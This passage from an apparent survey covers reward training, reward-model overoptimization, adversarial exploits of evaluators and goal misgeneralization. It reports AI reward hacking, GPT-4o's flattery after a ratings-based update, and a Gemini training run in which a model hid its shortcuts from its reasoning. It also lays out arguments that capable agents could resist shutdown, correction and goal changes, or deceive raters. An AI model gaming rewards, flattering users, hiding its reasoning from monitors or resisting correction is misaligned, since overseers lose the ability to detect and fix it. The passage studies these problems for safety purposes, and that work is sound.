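Knowing the parts was not enough for the two Qwen models, presumably because they never sampled a complete solution to learn from. Gemma did learn, but before reward training it had already solved six of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough to start from.

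Cai and colleagues supplied the missing successes using a teacher model. In each of three rounds, they sampled a model 256 times per problem to find problems at the edge of its ability, had the teacher write solutions to 20 of them, trained the model on these solutions, and then applied reward training. Across five models, average coverage at 256 samples rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5. The models became able to solve the test problem in 226 of the 538 cases where a base model had failed, but lost that ability in 38 other cases. Because the teacher's solutions added outside information and the study didn't include a model trained only on those solutions, we can't tell how much of the gain in coverage came from reward.

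*AuXSpec* (2026) describes a large gain without a teacher at the reward stage, in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal descriptions of what a program should do. Within 256 samples, the reward-trained model solved 33 of 300 problems that the starting model did not, while the starting model solved only one that the trained model did not. That difference is too lopsided to be luck. The starting model also solved fewer problems with 256 samples (85.7%) than the trained model did with eight (88.2%). This is the clearest counterexample here to the idea that starting models always catch up within a few hundred samples.

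The effect of reward training also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reward training applied directly to a partly pretrained model raised both its single-attempt accuracy and its coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts. When the same model first learned from demonstrations, reward training still raised single-attempt accuracy but lowered coverage.

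### Telling selection from creation

Zero successes in 256 samples shows only that the success rate is probably below about 1.2%. To tell a rare ability from a missing one, researchers would need to draw many more samples and check the reasoning to exclude lucky guesses. They would also need to record whether training ever sampled a complete solution. If reward training only selects among solutions the model already produces, it should fail whenever training samples no successful solution, as it did with Qu's Qwen models.

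Another test is to replace reward training with plain filtering. A developer can sample the base model many times, keep the answers the checker accepts, and train the model to imitate them. Li and Liu recommend this comparison because ordinary demonstrations may not contain the rare successes that a checker finds. If one round of filtering works as well as reward training, the gain comes from selecting among the base model's answers. If reward training solves problems for which filtering found no accepted answers, it has done more than select from the base model's answers.

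The two accounts can both be right about the same training run. Each update selects among answers that the current model can produce, but it also changes the model. A step that was rare at the start may be common by the hundredth update, and the model then produces solutions that the base model would almost never have written. AlphaZero is the extreme case because it began with random play. However, it learned from a tree search, which the language models in these experiments lacked.

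On present evidence, selection explains most of the gain on single mathematics problems, and the evidence for creation is strongest where a model learns to chain steps together. Most of these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they may underestimate the effect of long training on much larger models. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled reward training to a trillion parameters, still concludes that such training can build only on knowledge from pretraining.

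### Units that predict success

Evaluation may also take place inside the language model. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a probe, a small network that reads the activations in one layer, to predict whether the model would eventually answer correctly. The probe is a value function in the usual sense, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They then removed the probe's inputs one after another and found that it still worked with less than 1% of the layer's units, which they call "value neurons".

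One experiment tested whether a reward-trained model needs these units by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, solved 75.2% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH500 when no units were set to zero.

| Layer | Value units set to zero | Random units set to zero | Units chosen by a general measure of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
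| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Removing the units in layer 2 also cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8%. Factual recall changed much less, with scores rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

Xu and colleagues call this result preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on different sampled answers might pick different units. The chosen units may also overlap with those that have very large activations, and zeroing such units could disrupt the network regardless of what they represent. The importance measure's result in layer 3 shows that units chosen without reference to reward can also matter a great deal.

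The contrast with factual recall might instead reflect the length of the answers, since a mathematics solution has many steps and one mistake can ruin it. If damage to the network made each of 20 steps fail 5% of the time, only 36% of solutions would be correct, compared with 95% of one-step answers. A fairer comparison would use reasoning and recall tasks with answers of similar length. And since the tested model had already gone through reward training, the experiment can't show whether reward training or pretraining created the units.

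Xu and colleagues also looked for units that track changes in the forecast. They split each answer into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by sampling several continuations. A step that raises this chance from 40% to 80% gives a prediction error of +0.4 (without discounting), and a mistake that lowers it gives a negative error. Using a second probe, they found a similarly small set of units that predict these errors. They call these units "dopamine neurons" after the brain cells that signal unexpected reward. When they zeroed value units in earlier layers, the second set no longer predicted the errors.

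There is a theoretical reason to expect some information about value in a good policy. For a policy that is optimal under a bonus for randomness of strength $\tau$,

$$\ln \pi(a|s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}$$

This is the reweighting formula again, with all actions equally likely at the start. Xu and colleagues offer it as motivation, not proof. The formula determines how much better one action is than another but not $V(s)$, just as an implied reward leaves a constant undetermined for each question. A model could therefore choose well without representing its overall chance of success, so units that predict that chance are a separate finding.

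These units predict success, but a system can predict success without preferring it, just as a spectator can forecast who will win a match without caring about the result. Zeroing the units makes the model perform worse, but this doesn't show that the model chooses a line of reasoning because the units rate it highly. To test that, researchers could raise the units' activity for the worse of two possible next steps and see whether the model takes it. They could also retrain the model with rewards for wrong answers and check whether the units still predict correctness or switch to predicting the new reward.

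## What happens when an evaluator's errors are optimized against

Tree search, best-of-$N$ selection and reward training all favor options with high scores. An option can score high because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which. The more strongly a system optimizes for high scores, the more overrated options it finds.

### Why the winning score is too high

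Suppose 100 answers are each worth exactly 5 points, and the evaluator's scores have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 7.5, but the answer that gets it is still worth 5. With 10,000 answers, the highest score will be about 8.9. Although the scores are right on average, picking the highest one selects for a large positive error. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

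The curse does no harm here, since any other answer would have been just as good. If the answers differ in quality, picking the highest score helps, but less than the scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for a score that is the sum of true quality $X$ and an independent error $Z$ with mean zero, both normally distributed:

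$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score}] = \mathbb{E}[X] + (\text{score} - \mathbb{E}[X])\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and error vary equally, an answer that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 1.5 points above average. As in the best-of-$N$ formula, which uses the same normal model, error reduces the gain from selection, but more selection never lowers expected quality.

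True quality can fall when the evaluator makes larger errors on worse answers. Suppose ordinary answers are worth 5 and get scores with an error of 0.1 (one standard deviation), while strange answers are worth 3 and get scores with an error of 1. The evaluator is right on average about both kinds. A system samples equally many of each and returns the answer with the highest score:

| Samples of each kind | Average winning score | Chance that a strange answer wins | Average true quality |
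|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 15% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 71% | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | over 99.9% | 3.0 |

The score rises all the way down the table while the quality falls. MuZero's breadth-first search probably failed for this reason.

### Light and heavy tails

Even when error is independent of quality, selection can stop helping if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what this difference does to a score that adds an error to true quality. (The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

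If quality and error both have tails as thin as a normal distribution's, an extremely high score usually means that both are high. If only the error is heavy-tailed, such a score more likely comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that as a system keeps raising the score an answer needs to be accepted, the expected quality of accepted answers grows without limit in the first case, provided quality has no upper limit, and returns to the average of all answers in the second.

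If the evaluator's error is independent of quality, a better answer is at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so the average quality of the answers that pass doesn't fall below the starting average. It can fall below that level only if error and quality are linked, as with the strange answers in the table.

Penalizing a policy for moving away from its base model doesn't solve the heavy-tailed problem. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A policy could behave like the base model 99.9% of the time and pick answers with errors above 10,000, which average 20,000, the other 0.1%. This would raise the average score by 20 without changing quality, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence would rise by only about 0.01. With normal errors of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 20 would require a divergence of 200.

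Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails by scoring tens of thousands of token sequences. The scores of ordinary model-written text looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring sequences found only modest scores. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But the guarantee for light tails also requires independence, which they think real reward models violate.

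### A stand-in for human judgment

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive to collect at every stage of optimization, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices in 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

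They measured the amount of optimization as $d$, the square root of the divergence from the initial model. Two formulas fitted the gold score, the first for best-of-$n$ selection and the second for reinforcement learning:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly it later bends down. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. The curve returns to zero at $d = 4$, a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

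Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A language model with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Penalizing divergence had the same effect as stopping early.

According to Gao and colleagues, $\alpha$ reflects the shrinkage described above, and $\beta$ comes mostly from answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Collecting new comparisons during optimization should help with these unfamiliar answers but not with the shrinkage. If the formula for reinforcement learning restarts in each of $k$ rounds, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \ln k$, and $\alpha$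 stays the same.

Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

### Newer reward models

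Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much true improvement a given amount of comparison data can support. In their theoretical model, quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the gain can't exceed

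$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the allowed divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The data reveal nothing about an answer that never appears in a comparison. The best that any system can do is to find the best of the relevant answers that do appear, of which there are at most $2pM$ on average.

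With 300,000 comparisons and $p = 1/1000$, the limit is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise it only to 4.2. With 300,000 comparisons, increasing the divergence above 6.4 can't raise the limit and only makes the evaluator's errors more likely to determine which output is selected. Best-of-$N$ reaches that divergence at about 1,600 samples.

Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and the best gain at any number of samples up to 8,192 grew as the theory predicts. The square root of $\ln M$ fitted slightly better than $\ln M$ in most tests, and both fitted far better than $M$ or its square root. The exact curve is therefore less certain than the general finding that each new comparison adds much less than the ones before. The theory also doesn't fully explain why the curve fits, because it treats the quality of different answers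 as unrelated, whereas the proxies were tested on new questions and must have learned something general.

Evaluators that check individual steps of reasoning can fail too. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three such reward models, two Skywork models and one Qwen model. Rewording a solution hardly changed their scores, which is the correct behavior. But when the researchers paired a solution with the wrong question, the Qwen model often gave it the same high score as before.

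They then searched for meaningless additions that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. With 100 added tokens, the average score from the smaller Skywork model rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The additions had little effect on scores from Qwen's model, probably because it scores a solution by its worst step, so adding text can't make up for a bad one. Yet this model also failed as a training signal, because a policy can avoid bad steps by writing almost nothing of substance. Policies trained on the step scores reached rewards above 0.9 while solving less than 4% of competition problems, and Tiwari and colleagues attribute 43% of the gain in reward to style. The policy was a small model that probably solved few of these problems before training, so the result is stronger evidence that reward can rise without ability than that training destroys ability.

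*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small experiment with legal questions in which accuracy fell. Of 320 test questions, the model got 141 wrong after reward training that it had previously got right, and four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had more citations and legal jargon and were 86 words longer on average. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, accuracy on a set of 84 questions dropped from 50% to 33% while the recorded divergence was still below 0.01, so a small divergence doesn't prove that a model has stayed safe.

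In experiments with short programs, Reddy and Karmakar chose among 2,048 candidates by running each one, and average quality rose from 0.08 to 0.83. When they used a simple learned scorer instead, average quality peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.10. In a much larger space of possible programs, it leveled off rather than falling. They also asked a language model to write deceptive answers that would fool a judge. This didn't work, but picking the honest answers that the judge scored highest produced badly inflated scores.

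Optimizing against an imperfect evaluator doesn't always reduce true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer and therefore still ranks them correctly. The paper also cites theoretical work from 2025 in which true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favor the answers that optimization is likely to find.

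### Go programs that lose to weak players

In Go, an opponent can optimize against an evaluator's errors. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero that is much stronger than any human. The adversary won over 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level, but amateurs could easily beat the adversary.

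The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounds it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and predicts an almost certain win until shortly before it loses the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help during play.

KataGo knows the rules of Go, so its world model is perfect. Its evaluator is wrong about these positions, because it still gives KataGo a high chance of winning when a ring of its stones is about to be captured. Its policy prior may also steer the search away from the moves that would save the stones. KataGo learned from games against itself, in which such rings rarely mattered.

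In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the attack, training against a series of new adversaries, and using a different type of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly by using other versions of the ring to exploit similar errors that the defenses hadn't fixed.

### Rewards for the wrong thing

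Even an evaluator that predicts its target accurately can cause trouble if the target is wrong. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

The following week, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed the new reward had weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but the trial wasn't an independent check if those users also liked being flattered. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update. OpenAI changed several things at once and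 didn't publish an experiment that removed only the new reward, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a different accident at Google. A training run penalized the model for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could avoid it by not mentioning a shortcut as well as by not taking one.

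Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

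If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled while the openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. The 61% drop in wording would therefore be a very misleading measure of improvement. In a similar run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the wording stayed about as frequent, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The quoted figures don't show whether the penalty also caused the rise in shortcuts.

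### Means mistaken for ends

Learning a reward from people's choices can go wrong even with unlimited data and no errors in the choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but expect them to be good for their health. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that a common way to learn rewards confuses wanting something for itself with wanting what it leads to.

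Suppose a person compares two single steps that start in the same situation and lead to situations $s_1$ and $s_2$. A person who thinks ahead chooses according to the difference in value, $V(s_1) - V(s_2)$, which includes all the reward expected later. The standard method assumes that the choice reflects only immediate reward. If the comparisons connect all the situations, it therefore learns

$$\hat r(s) = V(s) + \text{constant}$$

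and more comparisons only make it more certain of the wrong answer. Like the bets on rain, the choices mix what the person wants with what the person expects.

Optimizing against an evaluator's errors can lead to the worst possible result. Suppose an agent waits in one state for 15 steps on average, passes through a preparation state where it loses 1 point, and reaches a goal state where it gains 20 before returning to the waiting state. This loop earns 19 points every 17 steps on average, or 1.12 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives 2 points for the preparation state and is otherwise correct. Under the learned reward, the loop earns 1.29 points per step, but staying in the preparation state earns 2. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there forever and actually loses 1 point per step.

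Something similar happened in 2018 in experiments with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to climb a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. In general, the danger is greatest when the real goal can't be reached often and a step toward it can be repeated at will. Marklund and colleagues prove their result about bad outcomes only for the three-state example, and people's choices may not fit their model exactly. When people compare longer recordings, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, but if the goal is valuable and rare enough, even a little value in the mixture leads to the same failure.

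### World models have errors too

Selection also favors overestimates that come from the world model. If $\hat P$ and $\hat V$ are a planner's estimates of the probabilities $P$ and the values $V$ of the next states, its total error in the expected value of what comes next is

$$\sum_{s'}\hat P\hat V - \sum_{s'}PV = \sum_{s'}(\hat P - P)V + \sum_{s'}\hat P(\hat V - V)$$

The first term on the right comes from the world model and the second from the evaluator. A planner that picks the highest estimate tends to choose actions for which the sum is large, whichever term makes it large.

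In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the reward is survival time. The agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from producing fireballs. It survived for about 2,100 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The reward was correct, so the agent failed entirely because it exploited wrong predictions. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, these tricks became unreliable, and the best agent survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game.

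Robot world models have errors that a planner could exploit in this way. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful sequences of robot actions and carried them out to see which now failed. A released model, trained further on its original data, gave about 80% of 484 simulated failures a value above 0.5, which indicates success. On average, it valued successful actions only 0.003 higher than failed ones. These errors are in the model's value output, so they are evaluator errors in the terms used here.

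The tests with a physical robot arm examined prediction itself. The model generated video of what would happen, and for 27 of 30 failing sequences the predicted result was closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure. Human raters found fewer of these errors. In one test before the repair, they judged that 8 of 15 predicted videos of failures showed success, while the automatic measure counted 13. A planner could exploit such errors, but Xu and colleagues didn't test whether one seeks them out.

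### What corrects each kind of error

Evaluators are therefore not unique in having errors that optimization can find. The larger difference is in how anyone notices and corrects them:

| Error | What reveals it | What can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| World model predicts the wrong outcome | Carrying out the action | Training on what happened |
| Value function overrates a situation | The reward that follows | Training on the reward earned |
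| Reward model misjudges what raters prefer | New ratings of the answers it now favors | Training on those ratings |
| Ratings reward the wrong thing | A measure that doesn't depend on the ratings | A different reward |

An agent that keeps learning while it acts can correct the first two errors by itself. If it overestimates how good an action is, it tends to take that action, and the real outcome then shows that the estimate was too high. A reward model's overestimate also draws the policy toward an action, but the policy then receives the overestimated reward. Nothing in the training reveals the error, so someone has to supply new judgments from outside.

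The effect of retraining depends heavily on the new data. Xu and colleagues repaired their robot models by training them on the altered sequences, both failed and successful, and the share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to between 30% and 43% in four models. In a shorter comparison, training on 140 altered sequences widened the gap between the values of successes and failures to 0.124, while training on 140 ordinary failures by the robot's own policy widened it to only 0.014. The altered sequences start like a success and then depart from it, so they may teach the model more about how a different action would have changed the outcome.

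Lowering a model's estimates does not by itself improve them. When Xu and colleagues labeled all the altered sequences as failures, including those that had succeeded, the model's estimates for successful actions also became too low. Better predictions did not reliably improve control either. On one set of simulated tasks, a repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before the repair, though performance barely changed in other tests.

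New labels improve a reward model most when they are for answers it currently rates highly. Reddy and Karmakar found these labels about ten times as efficient as labels for random answers. When they trained a policy against a fixed reward model, the true reward fell by 90%. In a second run, they kept refitting the reward model with real test results for 10% of the answers, and the policy ended with six times as much true reward as in the first run.

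Updating a reward model doesn't always prevent overoptimization for long. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy was overoptimizing it again within 200 training steps. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was much less prone to overoptimization.

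None of this helps if the new labels have the same fault as the old ones. More thumbs-up ratings would not have revealed the flattery, and more choices of the same kind make the confusion of means and ends permanent. The developer then needs a different source of information, such as a test for flattery or questions about why a person chose something.

A developer who can't find the remaining errors can instead optimize less. Cross and colleagues describe a railway controller that ranks three of four switch settings exactly as people do but gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. With enough optimization, the controller causes the crash. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction $q$ of the options it would normally consider. With $q = 10\%$, no option becomes more than ten times as likely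 as before, so a disaster that would have happened once in a million choices happens at most once in 100,000. The same limit applies to excellent options, so a quantilizer will still rarely choose one that was very unlikely before.

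## The argument that misalignment sits in the evaluator

An agent that acts on a false prediction usually finds out, but an agent with the wrong reward can collect it for years without any sign of trouble. Several writers on AI safety have built on this difference to argue that very capable agents will do harm mostly by aiming for the wrong things. Their ideas combine into one argument:

1. The world corrects false predictions, because what happens differs from what the agent expected.
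2. Nothing comparable corrects a wrong standard of success, because the training signal is itself the standard.
3. Pressure to be competent improves an agent's predictions whatever its goal is.
4. So in a very capable agent, the harmful errors that remain are mostly errors of evaluation.

### Any goal with any intelligence

The argument starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence roughly as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. It argues that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its ultimate aim can be, so a highly intelligent system could have the final goal of counting grains of sand. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

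One objection is that an intelligent enough agent would discover what is good and then want it. A forum post, *The domain of orthogonality*, argues that if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, many combinations of goals and intelligence are impossible. Better knowledge might then correct bad goals. Bostrom replies that an agent could predict and plan perfectly while lacking the faculty needed to grasp such truths. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man may be irrational but could still predict and plan excellently. The reply seems right for the agents discussed here, since an agent can learn to predict what people will call wrong without caring about it.

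Bostrom's thesis concerns only what is logically possible. To conclude anything about real systems, we also need to know which goals training tends to produce.

### Competence that spreads further than good aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2022) states the contrast between predictions and goals most clearly. Yudkowsky argues that questions about what the environment is like have essentially one answer, so a learner with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions, and training corrects the belief. But many goals are internally consistent, and if a goal fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere, "reality doesn't 'hit back'" to correct it.

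In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), his colleague Nate Soares argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, so they push different systems toward the same abilities. Nothing pushes a system as strongly toward using those abilities for its developers' goals, and Soares calls this use a "free parameter". He imagines developers who train a system to accept shutdown in many games. The system complies until its abilities start to work far outside its training, and then it avoids shutdown because it can't achieve its goals while switched off.

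Both writers rely heavily on the example of human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex and who later invented contraception. This is a single case, and Steven Byrnes doubts that it resembles AI training closely enough to support detailed conclusions. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) compares the programmer to an imaginary designer who gives people drives for sweet food and against injury, then checks that these work well in Africa 100,000 years ago. The designer returns today to find ice cream and video games. The drives are the same, but people have built a world in which the designer never tested them. On this view, a capable agent creates many of the unfamiliar situations in which its goals go wrong.

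### Byrnes's brain-like agent

In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2026) also describes a design in which the argument can be made exact. It is a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as he thinks the brain does. Its learned world model produces thoughts, including plans. A learned value function rates each plan, and the agent drops plans that seem bad. Code written by programmers produces the reward, just as circuits built into the brain produce pain and the pleasure of eating.

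Two mismatches can give the agent the wrong motivation. The reward may not match what the designers intended, a failure of "outer alignment", or the value function may not match the reward, a failure of "inner alignment". Both are faults in evaluators. Misalignment sits in the evaluator partly by definition, because Byrnes defines alignment as having the motivations the designers had in mind. In his terms, an agent with those motivations that causes a disaster through a false prediction is unsafe but not misaligned.

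Some of Byrnes's claims about the brain are contested. *Two subsystems* (2026) proposes that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem hold the built-in drives. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he lists evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker among those who would probably reject the idea that the cortex has no innate content. The division also resembles the triune brain theory, the discredited idea that evolution stacked newer layers on top of a "lizard brain". Byrnes rejects that evolutionary story, since the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of every layer, but he still divides the brain in two. He also traces all human desires, even the desire for justice, to innate drives. He argues for this partly from Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from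 an "is", which he admits not everyone accepts.

Programmers could build an agent of this design even if the brain works differently. But if the cortex has innate knowledge, the brain is weaker evidence that learning from scratch can reach human intelligence. Byrnes also warns against applying conclusions about language models to such agents. He thinks language models get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitation, which makes them a very different kind of algorithm.

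### Predictions that nothing checks

An agent can correct only the predictions it tests. Suppose it believes an action is safe, but the action causes an accident once in 1,000 uses. After 100 uses, there is a 90% chance that no accident has happened, and the agent's belief looks well supported. If the agent instead wrongly expects an action to end badly, it will avoid the action and never learn otherwise. When an effect takes decades to appear, the agent can't correct its prediction in time, and when the first failure is irreversible, the correction comes too late.

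Rewards can also correct a value function, but Byrnes worries that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. If trainers punish every lie they catch, the resulting rewards fit an aversion to lying and an aversion to getting caught equally well. A capable agent also keeps having new ideas, for which it has no past rewards. Its world model has to extrapolate for new ideas too, but if the agent tries one, it can compare its prediction with what happens. The reward it then receives is informative only if the reward function scores the new outcome as the designers would.

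### People can change the reward

Developers can still correct a wrong reward from outside. Byrnes describes the usual routine, in which developers train the agent and watch what it does. If it does something unwanted, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire. Developers of such an agent can add rewards for passing checkpoints along the course.

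This routine works as long as people can see the misbehavior and the agent doesn't interfere. Byrnes expects both conditions to fail eventually, because a good enough planner with an unwanted goal would treat correction as an obstacle to plan around. Bostrom explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. Yudkowsky adds that human raters make systematic errors, and that deceiving the raters is another way to get high ratings.

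Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue, contrary to Soares, that alignment may generalize further than capabilities. As Byrnes summarizes their case, people find it much easier to judge an outcome than to bring it about. Byrnes, for example, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. People could therefore teach an AI preferences about things that nobody can do yet. The experiments in which language models checked answers better than they produced them give this some support, although the advantage shrank or vanished on some of the hardest questions. Byrnes replies that the preferences must also persist when the agent's concepts and options change.

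Agents can keep preferences they learned from an old reward after they are retrained on a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in small mazes. They then retrained copies of these agents to reach other objects, producing 96 agents trained in two stages. When the agents chose between pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, preferences from the first stage persisted, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued it more and learned a weaker preference for the second goal's other feature. Reversing the order of the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. A developer who corrects the reward and sees the right behavior in training may therefore still have an agent that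 partly pursues the old goal in other situations.

### Better predictions for a bad goal

A competent agent needs good predictions, but mainly of whatever its tasks depend on, as value-equivalent models show. Training an agent on many varied tasks plausibly improves its predictions in general. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers how this affects an agent that plans with a world model and a reward model. A better world model should help if the agent fails because it is incompetent, but could make matters worse if the reward model is systematically biased, because the agent would then plan more competently for the wrong goal.

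Suppose an agent has the right goal in 990 of 1,000 tasks and a harmful goal in the other 10. It does harm when it botches a task with the right goal or succeeds at a task with a harmful goal.

| | Fails at 20% of what it attempts | Fails at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from botched tasks | 198 | 1 |
| Harm from achieving the wrong goal | 8 | 10 |
| Share due to the wrong goal | 4% | 91% |

As predictions improve, wrong goals come to cause most of the harm, as the argument concludes. But the number of harmful outcomes falls from 206 to 11, so the more competent agent is more dangerous only if achieving a bad goal does far more damage than an accident. It might, because a competent agent can bring about very bad outcomes that a less competent one would never reach. The example also assumes that the share of harmful goals stays at 1%. If developers use more capable systems to find and correct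 bad goals, that share could fall too.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiments on wrong goals used a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what earned it reward.

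*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) both stress that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the goal correctly. This fault and a badly chosen reward can occur in the same system. One way to tell them apart is to check how the agent scores on the reward it was trained with. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores well on it, while the CoinRun agent scored poorly.

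Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. They compared the agent with a program that only makes random moves to the right:

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
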